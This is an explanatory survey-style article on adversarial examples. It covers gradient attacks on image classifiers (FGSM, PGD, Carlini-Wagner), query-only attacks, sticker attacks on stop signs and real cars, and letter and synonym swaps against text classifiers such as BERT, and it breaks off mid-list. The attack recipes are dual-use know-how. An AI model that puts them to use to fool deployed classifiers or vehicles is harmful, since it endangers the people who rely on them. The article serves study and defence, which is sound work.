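# Adversarial examples in vision, language and reinforcement learning, and how they differ from decision-theoretic weaknesses

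## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen so that a trained model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. In course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), an image-recognition model labels a photograph of a pig "pig" with 91% confidence. When a carefully computed pattern of noise, multiplied by 0.005, is added to the photograph, the same model labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence. Lecture notes from MIT also use a pig and an airliner, with noise too faint for the human eye to see. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a different failure, in which an agent understands the terms of every bet it is offered and still accepts a combination that loses fifty cents however the facts turn out. That loss comes from the rule the agent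 uses to choose after reading its input correctly, whereas the altered photograph exploits the way a model reads its input.

### Classifiers, gradients and agents

A classifier is a program that takes an input, encoded as numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) represents a handwritten digit as a grayscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, or a list of 784 numbers. Each number records the brightness of one pixel from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts the list on a scale from 0 to 1. Color photographs need three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue.

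A neural network calculates a label from the list using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds in images with known labels and computes a loss, a single number that is large when the correct label gets a low score. The developer then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The developer moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and after many repetitions the network becomes good at the task.

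The loss has a slope with respect to each pixel as well as each weight. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and calculate the pixel slopes to find which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the model's answer worse. Most attacks on images start from this calculation.

A reinforcement-learning agent makes a sequence of decisions. At each step it receives an observation (the screen of a video game, say), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward, such as the change in the score. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible over time. If the policy is a neural network that takes in pixels, it resembles a classifier whose labels are actions, and an attacker can tamper with its input in much the same way. Unlike a classifier's mistake, a wrong action changes what the agent observes next, so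 mistakes can accumulate.

### The formal definition

Write x for the original list of numbers, y for its correct label, f for the classifier and δ (delta) for the perturbation, meaning the list of changes that the attacker adds. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which combines a list of changes into one overall size, and ε (epsilon), the attacker's budget, is the limit on that size. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives essentially this definition, but allows any measure of similarity in place of the norm. Many papers also require that the model classify the original x correctly, and some require only that the label change.

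The two most common norms are L-infinity (L∞) and L2. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the customary L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny color pictures of animals and vehicles. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. The budget is dangerous because the attacker can change every pixel at once.

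The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel of a 784-pixel digit by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 size of about 0.88. Changing only one pixel from black to white produces an L2 size of exactly 1. The two changes are nearly equal in L2, but the single-pixel change is about 32 times larger in L∞.

The right ε also depends on the data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from the precision of digital images, which discard differences finer than 1/255 of the pixel range. A classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. For handwritten digits, they use a much larger ε of 0.25, because each pixel roughly records ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits easily.

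### Threat models

Studying an attacker without limits is pointless, because someone who can rewrite the network's weights, or replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner, can always get the label they want. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. Carlini and colleagues call for a threat model for every defense, even one with no security purpose, because without stated limits no experiment can properly refute the claim that the defense works.

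*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a common division of attacks by the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the model returns any label other than "cat". A targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns a label the attacker chose in advance, such as "dog". In some settings, the attacker's goal determines the target. For example, someone who writes malware wants the detector to label it harmless, and gains nothing if the detector labels a harmless program malicious.

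Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks them and has to work from the model's outputs on queries or from a surrogate, which is the attacker's own substitute for the target model. Carlini and colleagues advise testing defenses against white-box attackers, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a design should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defense that truly holds against white-box attackers will also hold against black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow.

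A success rate alone means very little, and this is true outside image benchmarks too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing the success rate of a patch that degrades a robot's performance with that of a hidden trigger that produces one chosen behavior, because the two rates measure different risks.

### Poisoned data and ordinary mistakes

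An adversarial example alters the input to a trained model and leaves the model unchanged. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) also calls this "evasion", a term from security. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, which makes the model itself flawed. The kind of poisoning most easily confused with an adversarial example is a backdoor, in which the attacker trains the model to respond to a hidden trigger. The model might then classify a stop sign that carries the trigger as a speed-limit sign. It may be impossible to tell from the photograph alone which attack took place. However, an attacker has to plant a backdoor, while the network in the pig example was vulnerable without any such tampering.

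Ordinary test error occurs without an attacker. A classifier that is 95% accurate on fresh images gets one in twenty wrong, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that an adversary could submit unaltered pictures until one is misclassified. They call this the test set attack. Their real-world example is a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. People fooled it with a traffic cone, a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. These pictures differ from ordinary test error because someone chose them to make the app fail, so they count as adversarial examples under the broad definition, even without a perturbation.

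Perturbations computed to fool a network can cause far more errors than stronger random noise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network on handwritten digits to a test error of about 1.5%. Perturbations computed for that network reduced its accuracy to 0%, with a typical change per pixel of about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale. Random noise with a typical size of 1, some sixteen times stronger, made the digits hardly readable for people but still left the network's accuracy at 51%. The failures therefore occur at inputs that random sampling rarely hits, which is also why a normal test can miss them. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attacker can search for the fault deliberately instead of sampling at random.

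### Who decides that the right answer is the same?

The label y in the formal definition belongs to the original picture, and nothing in the formula checks that it still fits the altered one. For pictures, the standard for the correct label is human judgment. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) represents this judgment with a "labeling oracle" O, which returns the label that people would give an input, or a garbage label if the input shows nothing recognizable. An adversarial example is then any input x* that someone has created so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). This definition captures the intended meaning, but it is hard to use because people can't label every candidate image. As a substitute, researchers keep the norm of δ small and assume that O(x + δ) = O(x).

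That assumption fails in both directions. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel. A viewer will hardly notice, but for most images the change is large in any of these norms because so many pixels take on a neighbor's value. A small budget therefore rules out many harmless-looking changes that a real attacker could use.

Conversely, a change inside the budget can alter what the picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues turned a "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels. They also altered digits by hand, changing each pixel by up to 0.4, and human labelers agreed on a new label in 88% of cases. They then tested such images on a model proven to keep the original label for 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The guarantee was sound, but the model agreed with the human labelers on only 12% of the handmade images, whose labels should have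 changed.

Attacks on photographs typically use a budget of 8/255, far smaller than 0.4, which mostly leaves the correct label unchanged. In a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label. That figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary networks, because the attack targeted a network hardened against attacks, and perturbations built on hardened networks fool people more easily.

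Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect measure of distance, one that would close the gap, is as hard as the classification task itself. Suppose every picture of a digit were closer to all other pictures of that digit than to any picture of something else. Then anyone could classify new pictures perfectly by comparing each one with a known example of every digit and copying the label of the nearest.

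Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real system whose attackers need their changes to be imperceptible to people, and found no compelling case. For example, a vandal who wants to confuse self-driving cars can knock over the stop sign. A pirate who streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, since viewers will tolerate the visible change.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly also fail against a less restricted attacker. That seems right, so failing a small-norm test is good evidence that a model is weak, though passing one is much poorer evidence that it is safe. *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial research into language models, finds that progress has been slow even on the narrow problem of small-norm perturbations. It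 also argues that general-purpose language models have made matters worse, since they have no single well-defined task to secure.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Adversarial examples predate deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace their study to work on spam filters in 2004. Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, examined filters that were linear classifiers. Such a filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. A spammer can bring the total under the threshold by misspelling the words with the highest weights and adding words common in legitimate mail, while keeping the advertisement readable.

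For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli attributed this low success rate to the attack, which suited linear classifiers but was too simple for nonlinear ones.

Biggio and colleagues followed the gradient instead. The detectors they attacked counted keywords in PDF files, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing content tends to corrupt the file. After 5 to 10 additions, a linear detector almost always classified the malicious file as harmless. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, but largely because their gradient was close to zero for most malicious files, so the attack had no direction to follow. The attack worked better once the researchers added a term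 that pulled each file toward the typical features of harmless ones. The same method made a linear classifier mistake a "3" for a "7", although the altered digit looked only slightly like a 7.

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in the same year, though they weren't working on a security problem. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that would make a network give an image a chosen label. They expected visible changes to the background or to the shape of the object, but the changes were almost invisible, and the search worked for every image they tried on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, the image-recognition network AlexNet labeled all the altered versions "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues also introduced the name "adversarial examples" and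 found that many of these images fool other networks trained separately.

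## How are images changed so that a classifier misreads them?

Szegedy and colleagues had to run a slow numerical search for every picture they altered. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found a formula that needs only one gradient calculation. Most later attacks build on this formula. Some apply it many times, and others estimate the gradient when the attacker can't compute it.

### One step along the gradient

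Write J(x, y) for the network's loss on an image x with correct label y, and ∇J for the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes almost along a straight line:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σ ∇Jᵢ · δᵢ

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and +ε. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can settle the terms separately. Where the slope is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε, and where it is negative, to lower it by ε. This gives

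δ = ε · sign(∇J(x, y)),

where "sign" turns each positive slope into +1 and each negative one into −1. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It ignores how steep each slope is, because an L∞ budget applies to each value separately and the attacker can't save budget on one pixel to spend it on another. To obtain a particular wrong label t, the attacker computes the loss for t instead and moves against its gradient: δ = −ε · sign(∇J(x, t)).

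On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, the method made a simple linear classifier misread 99.9% of the altered digits. A type of neural network called a maxout network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15%. This ε can't be compared directly with the customary 8/255, because the researchers had rescaled the images first.

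An attacker can move a classifier's score a long way by making many small changes that all push it in the same direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every number by 8/255 (about 0.031), up where the weight is +1 and down where it is −1, the score moves by 3,072 × 0.031, or about 96. If the attacker chooses each sign at random, the perturbation has the same L∞ and L2 size, but most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.031, or about 1.7.

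The advantage of choosing the signs is a factor of √n for n inputs, so it grows with the size of the picture, from about 55 here to about 518 for a color photograph of 299 × 299 pixels. If the weights have an average size of m, the chosen change moves the score by εmn. The one-step formula is exact for a truly linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They consider linear behavior the main cause of adversarial examples in neural networks too.

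In a deep network the straight line is only an approximation, and it gets worse farther from the original picture. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the method causes an error rate of roughly 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, for any ε from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, so allowing a change sixteen times larger barely affects the error rate.

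### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again and take another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, moved each pixel value by 1 out of 255 per step and cut off any change that exceeded ε. With a budget of 8, their rule gave ten steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point and made the procedure, projected gradient descent, the standard test of a defense. It works as follows:

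1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range for a pixel.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and if there is time, start again from another random point and keep the best result.

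As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇J(xᵏ, y)) ),

where xᵏ is the picture after k steps and Π is the projection, the pulling back in step 4. (Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss. Descent on the negative of the loss is the same thing.)

If a pixel's original value is 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, the value may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 107 and the slope is positive, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. By the next round all the other pixels have moved too, and the slope at this one may have turned negative. If it has, the value drops to 106, a correction the one-step method cannot make.

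The difference shows most clearly on networks that are hard to attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Testing with the one-step attack alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

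Mądry and colleagues tested whether a better search could do much more damage by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. From this, the team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better. Their evidence concerns how hard it is to find points with a far higher loss, and they conceded that isolated ones might exist. Later evaluations often use AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that includes tuned versions of projected gradient descent.

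### The smallest change that works

The gradient-step attacks fix a budget and do as much damage as possible within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that produces it. They minimized

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ),

where the first term is the squared L2 size of the perturbation and g measures how far the target label is from winning. If Zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, before it converts the scores into probabilities, and t is the target, then

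g(x′) = max( (highest Zᵢ among the other labels) − Zₜ, 0 ).

Suppose "pig" has a raw score of 8 and the target "airliner" has 3. Then g is 5, and the minimization changes the picture to close the gap. Once the two scores are equal, g is 0 and only the size term is left, so the minimization shrinks the perturbation as far as it can without losing the new label. An attacker can make the mistake more confident by replacing the 0 in the formula with −κ, so that "airliner" must lead by κ, but this requires a larger perturbation.

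The constant c determines how much weight the attack gives to fooling the classifier relative to keeping the change small. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely worked when c was below 0.1 and always worked when c was above 1, but the changes were then larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. When they compared versions of the attack, they ran 20 rounds of that search with 10,000 gradient steps in each.

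Each pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensured this without clipping by writing each pixel of the altered picture as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the value stays in range whatever w is.

Using raw scores instead of the usual training loss improves the attack. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of g, and the best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three. The usual training loss did badly because its slope is tiny near the original picture and steep near the adversarial example, so a constant c large enough to start the search is about a million times too large by the end.

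The table compares the methods under L∞, using a version of the attack adapted to that norm. The target label is random, and the sizes are on the 0-to-1 scale and averaged over successful attacks.

| Method | CIFAR-10: size | CIFAR-10: success | ImageNet: size | ImageNet: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.029 | 51% | 0.064 | 2% |
| Repeated gradient sign | 0.014 | 100% | 0.01 | 99% |
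| Carlini and Wagner | 0.013 | 100% | 0.006 | 100% |

Most of the gain comes from repeating the step. The more elaborate optimization adds little on CIFAR-10, though it nearly halves the perturbation on ImageNet. When any wrong label counted as success, even the one-step method succeeded on every ImageNet picture, with an average change of 0.004, or one level on the 0-to-255 scale. The network, Inception v3, had no special defense.

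Carlini and Wagner also built an attack that minimizes L0 distance, which counts how many pixels change but not by how much. The attack starts with every pixel free to change. It then repeatedly resets the pixel that contributes least to its original value and freezes it there, until the attack no longer works. On CIFAR-10, changing an average of 13 of the 1,024 pixels was enough to make the classifier output a target label chosen at random.

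Carlini and Wagner's L2 and L∞ attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, but never more than a few minutes per image. They showed that at least one defense had only appeared to work. Defensive distillation, a training method, had reportedly cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. It did so largely by making networks so confident that the gradient rounded to zero in the computer's arithmetic, much the same obstacle that Biggio and colleagues had met with PDF files. Carlini and Wagner attacked the raw scores instead and succeeded on every image.

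### Attacks that only ask questions

All these methods need a model's weights. A black-box attacker with no surrogate model, such as a user of an online service, has to query the target instead.

If the service returns a score for each label, the attacker can measure each slope with one query by raising one pixel value slightly and checking how the score changes. A CIFAR-10 picture then takes 3,073 queries per gradient, including one for the unaltered picture, so twenty gradient steps take about 61,000. For a photograph of 299 × 299 pixels, twenty steps would take more than five million. Practical attacks use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once in random directions and keeping the changes that lower the correct label's score.

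Many services return only the final label, which makes attacks much harder. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that a small change almost never alters the label unless the image is already close to the decision boundary, the surface where the network switches from one label to another. Queries far from the boundary therefore give the attacker almost no information.

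The attacker therefore starts on the far side of the boundary. In *GuidedRay* (2026), an attacker who wants the label "airliner" starts with one or more real pictures that the network already labels "airliner". The attacker blends such a picture with the original and repeatedly halves the range of blends that contains the boundary. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. The attacker must then find a point on the boundary closer to the original. Boundary Attack, an early method from 2018, takes random steps along the boundary while gradually moving toward the original. Newer methods estimate which direction shortens the distance fastest.

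The threat model includes the number of queries an attacker may make, because without a limit the attacker could keep querying the classifier. *GuidedRay* fixes a maximum in advance, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) counts an attack as a failure if it finds no valid adversarial example within the limit.

*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the classifier's labels. It starts from a picture that already gets the wrong label and restores groups of its numbers to their original values. After each restoration it sends one query, and it keeps the restoration only if the label is still wrong. A small reinforcement-learning program sets the size of the groups. On CIFAR-10, the attack produced the attacker's chosen label in 61% of cases while changing at most 1% of the numbers, or about ten pixels. The best earlier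 method in the comparison reached 25%.

The attack needs many queries because at its coarsest setting it restores only 0.4% of the remaining changes per query. If almost every number in the starting picture differs from the original, reducing that share to 1% takes more than 200 queries even when every test succeeds. In practice, tests fail more often as fewer changes remain, so the attack needs more queries than that.

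### One pattern for many pictures

An attacker who doesn't know in advance which picture the classifier will receive can use a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors on most of the images it is added to. To compute one, the attacker takes a large collection of images and looks for the δ, within the budget, that maximizes the average of J(x + δ, y) over the collection.

Finding one pattern that works on many images is easy for the linear model that separates 3s from 7s. Its slopes are its weights, so the same pattern is the best attack on every 3, and the negative of that pattern is the best attack on every 7. A deep network's slopes differ from image to image, so the attacker has to go through a collection of images repeatedly, adjusting the shared pattern each time. The attacker can then add the finished pattern to new pictures without recalculating it.

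*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) applied this idea physically, by putting a sticker with a pattern of dots on the camera. The perturbation then appears in every photograph, and nobody has to touch the objects being photographed.

An adversarial patch gives up on faint changes altogether. The attacker may change a small region as much as desired and must leave the rest alone:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

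Here p is the pattern on the patch, and M is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. To make the patch work wherever it appears, the attacker averages the loss over many backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations while optimizing p. People can see the patch, but they still recognize a stop sign with a sticker on it as a stop sign.

### Printing the attack

A perturbation in the physical world has to pass through a printer, the air and a camera before it reaches the network. To test whether perturbations still work after this process, Kurakin and colleagues printed ordinary and altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone under indoor light, and gave the cropped photographs to the classifier for which they had computed the attack.

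When pixel values could change by at most 16 out of 255, the classifier correctly labelled 79.8% of the ordinary pictures after they were printed and photographed, and 36.4% of those altered with the fast gradient sign method. Printing and photographing undid only 12.5% of the one-step attacks that had worked on the computer, compared with 40.4% of the attacks made with repeated steps and 72.2% of those that aimed for the label the network considered least likely. The attacks that work best on a computer were therefore the least effective once printed. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtler perturbations these attacks use, which small distortions destroy more easily.

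An attacker can compensate for the effects of printing by including the printer in the calculation. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) found that perturbations computed without the printer failed after printing, whether the attack used one step or many. The revised attacks computed the loss from the network's response to a photograph of the printed picture, then passed the gradient back as if printing had changed nothing. With budgets of 2 to 16 out of 255, they reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero in many cases. Fine perturbations can therefore survive printing, at least under the conditions the attacker optimized them for.

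### The stop-sign dispute

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that attacks on traffic signs are a minor concern because a camera on a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 meters, and ran YOLO, a widely used detector, on the photographs. At 0.5 meters, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered with repeated gradient steps. At 1.5 meters, it found 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect.

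This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The researchers computed their perturbations for single digital images, without trying to make them work at several distances. YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 meters, which leaves little room for an attack to show an effect. Another of their attacks, computed against a sign classifier, worked better from farther away. At 1.5 meters, the detector found only 7% of the signs altered by that attack, compared with 30% of the unaltered ones.

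Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, made distance and angle part of the optimization. They collected photographs of stop signs under varied conditions and added versions with artificial changes in brightness, cropping and position. They then looked for one perturbation that would work on all of them, by minimizing

λ‖M · δ‖ + N + average of J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), t).

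The mask M confines the change to sticker-shaped regions of the sign, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on large changes. N is a penalty for colors that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the loss for the target label t, averaged over the photographs xᵢ. Tᵢ moves and turns the stickers to match the sign's position in each photograph. To choose where the stickers go, the researchers first optimized over the whole sign with a penalty that concentrates the change in a few places, then put the mask on those places.

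The result was a set of black and white rectangles that could pass for graffiti. The first target was a small network that distinguishes 17 American road signs with 91% accuracy. In a stationary test, the researchers photographed the altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The network classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs. Stickers shaped like the words "LOVE" and "HATE" succeeded in 10 of 15, and four of the five failures were at the shortest distance. A second network, trained mostly on German signs, classified the sign with the rectangles as "Speed Limit 80" in 12 of 15.

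The researchers then drove toward the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a phone mounted on the car, and classified every tenth frame. The first network classified the stickered sign as "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of those frames, and the attack on the second network succeeded in 87.5%. In comparison videos of an unaltered stop sign, the first network classified every frame correctly.

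These results answer the objection about distance and angle for a classifier whose weights the attacker knows. The percentages are rough because each stationary test used only 15 photographs. The larger problem is that the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they later cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the success rate for the target label fell to 70% for the first network and 60% for the second. The networks still misclassified the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

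No one crops a car's images, so the car needs a detector, which finds and labels the objects in a whole scene. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from the stop-sign study. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that the earlier tests had largely left out the effect of distance and angle, because cropping closely and resizing removes most of it. A detector also places its boxes imprecisely, so an attack has to work wherever the sign sits in the box.

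The objection was right about those signs, but not about detectors in general. Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their method fooled YOLO, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017) also presented patterns that worked on detectors. But distance from the camera still reduced the attack's success rate when *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested printed traffic signs with patches along their edges. Part of that drop may be because the researchers printed the signs on A4 paper, which made them much smaller than real ones.

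### Attacks on real cars

The closed systems in commercial cars are harder to study than research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system under real driving conditions. The security company McAfee misled the camera system of an older Tesla without any optimization, by putting a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed-limit sign. Each result concerns a single system, so they are weak evidence about cars in general.

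Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from best-selling brands. They rebuilt three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and used each to make stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the car. They computed the stickers using two public detectors, because the cars' own software is secret. Then they drove past the signs at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop parking lot, three times for each combination of car, sign, attack and detector.

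Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two worked every time, both hiding the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for their attacks on other research models. One of the two successes used the Eykholt attack, although the original paper on it had left attacks without access to the weights as an open question.

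Part of the explanation may be that cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the stickers work at each with an independent probability of 90%, they hide the sign on about 35% of drives. Making a car detect a sign that doesn't exist is much easier, because one false detection is enough. With an independent 10% chance at each of ten moments, the attack succeeds on about 65% of drives.

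When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to allow for this memory, the reported success rates of some attacks that hide real signs fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector's weights. The memory also retains a false sign until the car has passed it.

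## How are attacks made on text, which cannot be changed by tiny amounts?

An image attack can brighten a pixel by 3% and leave the picture looking the same. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, because a language model's input is a sequence of tokens (characters, words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, and no token is 3% of the way from "good" to "bad". Every edit is also visible to anyone who compares the two versions.

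Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, replace the limit on the norm with four kinds of constraint. An attacker may have to preserve the meaning, keep the grammar correct, change few characters, or avoid making readers suspicious. In Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", writing "winter's day" changes the meaning, and writing "compares thee" breaks the grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" does neither, but readers would doubt that Shakespeare wrote it. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker. A plagiarist, for example, needs correct grammar.

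Attacks on text usually require that a change preserve the meaning, rather than that it have a small norm. This standard is looser because no formula measures meaning exactly. A change can also preserve the meaning but alter the correct label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this if the classifier's job is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

The attacks of 2017 to 2020 targeted small models, each trained for one task. General-purpose language models have since replaced most of them, so the success rates below don't measure how well attacks work on current models.

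### Swapping letters

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient even though text can't change gradually. Their target was a network that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. The network receives each letter as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the actual letter is 1 and all the others are 0. Swapping the letter a for the letter b therefore lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. By the same straight-line approximation that the fast gradient sign method uses for pixels, swapping the letter at position i changes the loss J by about

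∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a),

where xᵢ(a) is the entry for a at that position and xᵢ(b) the entry for b. If the slope is −0.2 for the present letter and 0.9 for its replacement, the estimated rise in the loss is 1.1.

A single gradient calculation gives all the slopes, so the attacker can rank every possible swap at once. Trying the swaps one by one would be far slower, because a text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 70 allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 single-character swaps.

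The estimate is rough because it uses a straight line to approximate the effect of replacing one letter with another. HotFlip therefore makes one change at a time and recalculates the gradient after each. It also keeps the ten most promising versions of the text at each step, because the best first swap may not be part of the best combination of swaps.

In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the network's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Science/Technology" (95% confidence). The attack could change up to 10% of the characters in a text but needed only 4.18% on average, and it fooled the ordinary network on 98% of the test set. People's median accuracy at identifying the topic fell only from 87.5% on the original stories to 85.7% on the altered ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues then trained the network on altered texts, which cut the attack's success rate to 69%.

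Character changes do so much damage because the network builds its representation of a word from the word's characters. When an exclamation mark turned "past" into "pas!t", the words with the most similar representations were "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor". The attack avoided producing real words so that the meaning would not change, but a spelling checker could therefore flag most of its edits.

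Swapping whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed at most two replacements per review, each with a similar meaning and the same part of speech as the original word. They fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

### Swapping words for synonyms

Two years later, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, reported far higher success rates with a word-swapping attack called TextFooler. It needs no gradients, only the confidence scores that the model returns. It works as follows:

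1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct label falls. If the score drops from 0.90 to 0.55 without the word "delightful", that word has an importance of 0.35. (If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's score.)
2. Rank the words by importance and leave out function words such as "the".
3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms. Each word has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a candidate's embedding must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original's, where 1 is a perfect match.
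4. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
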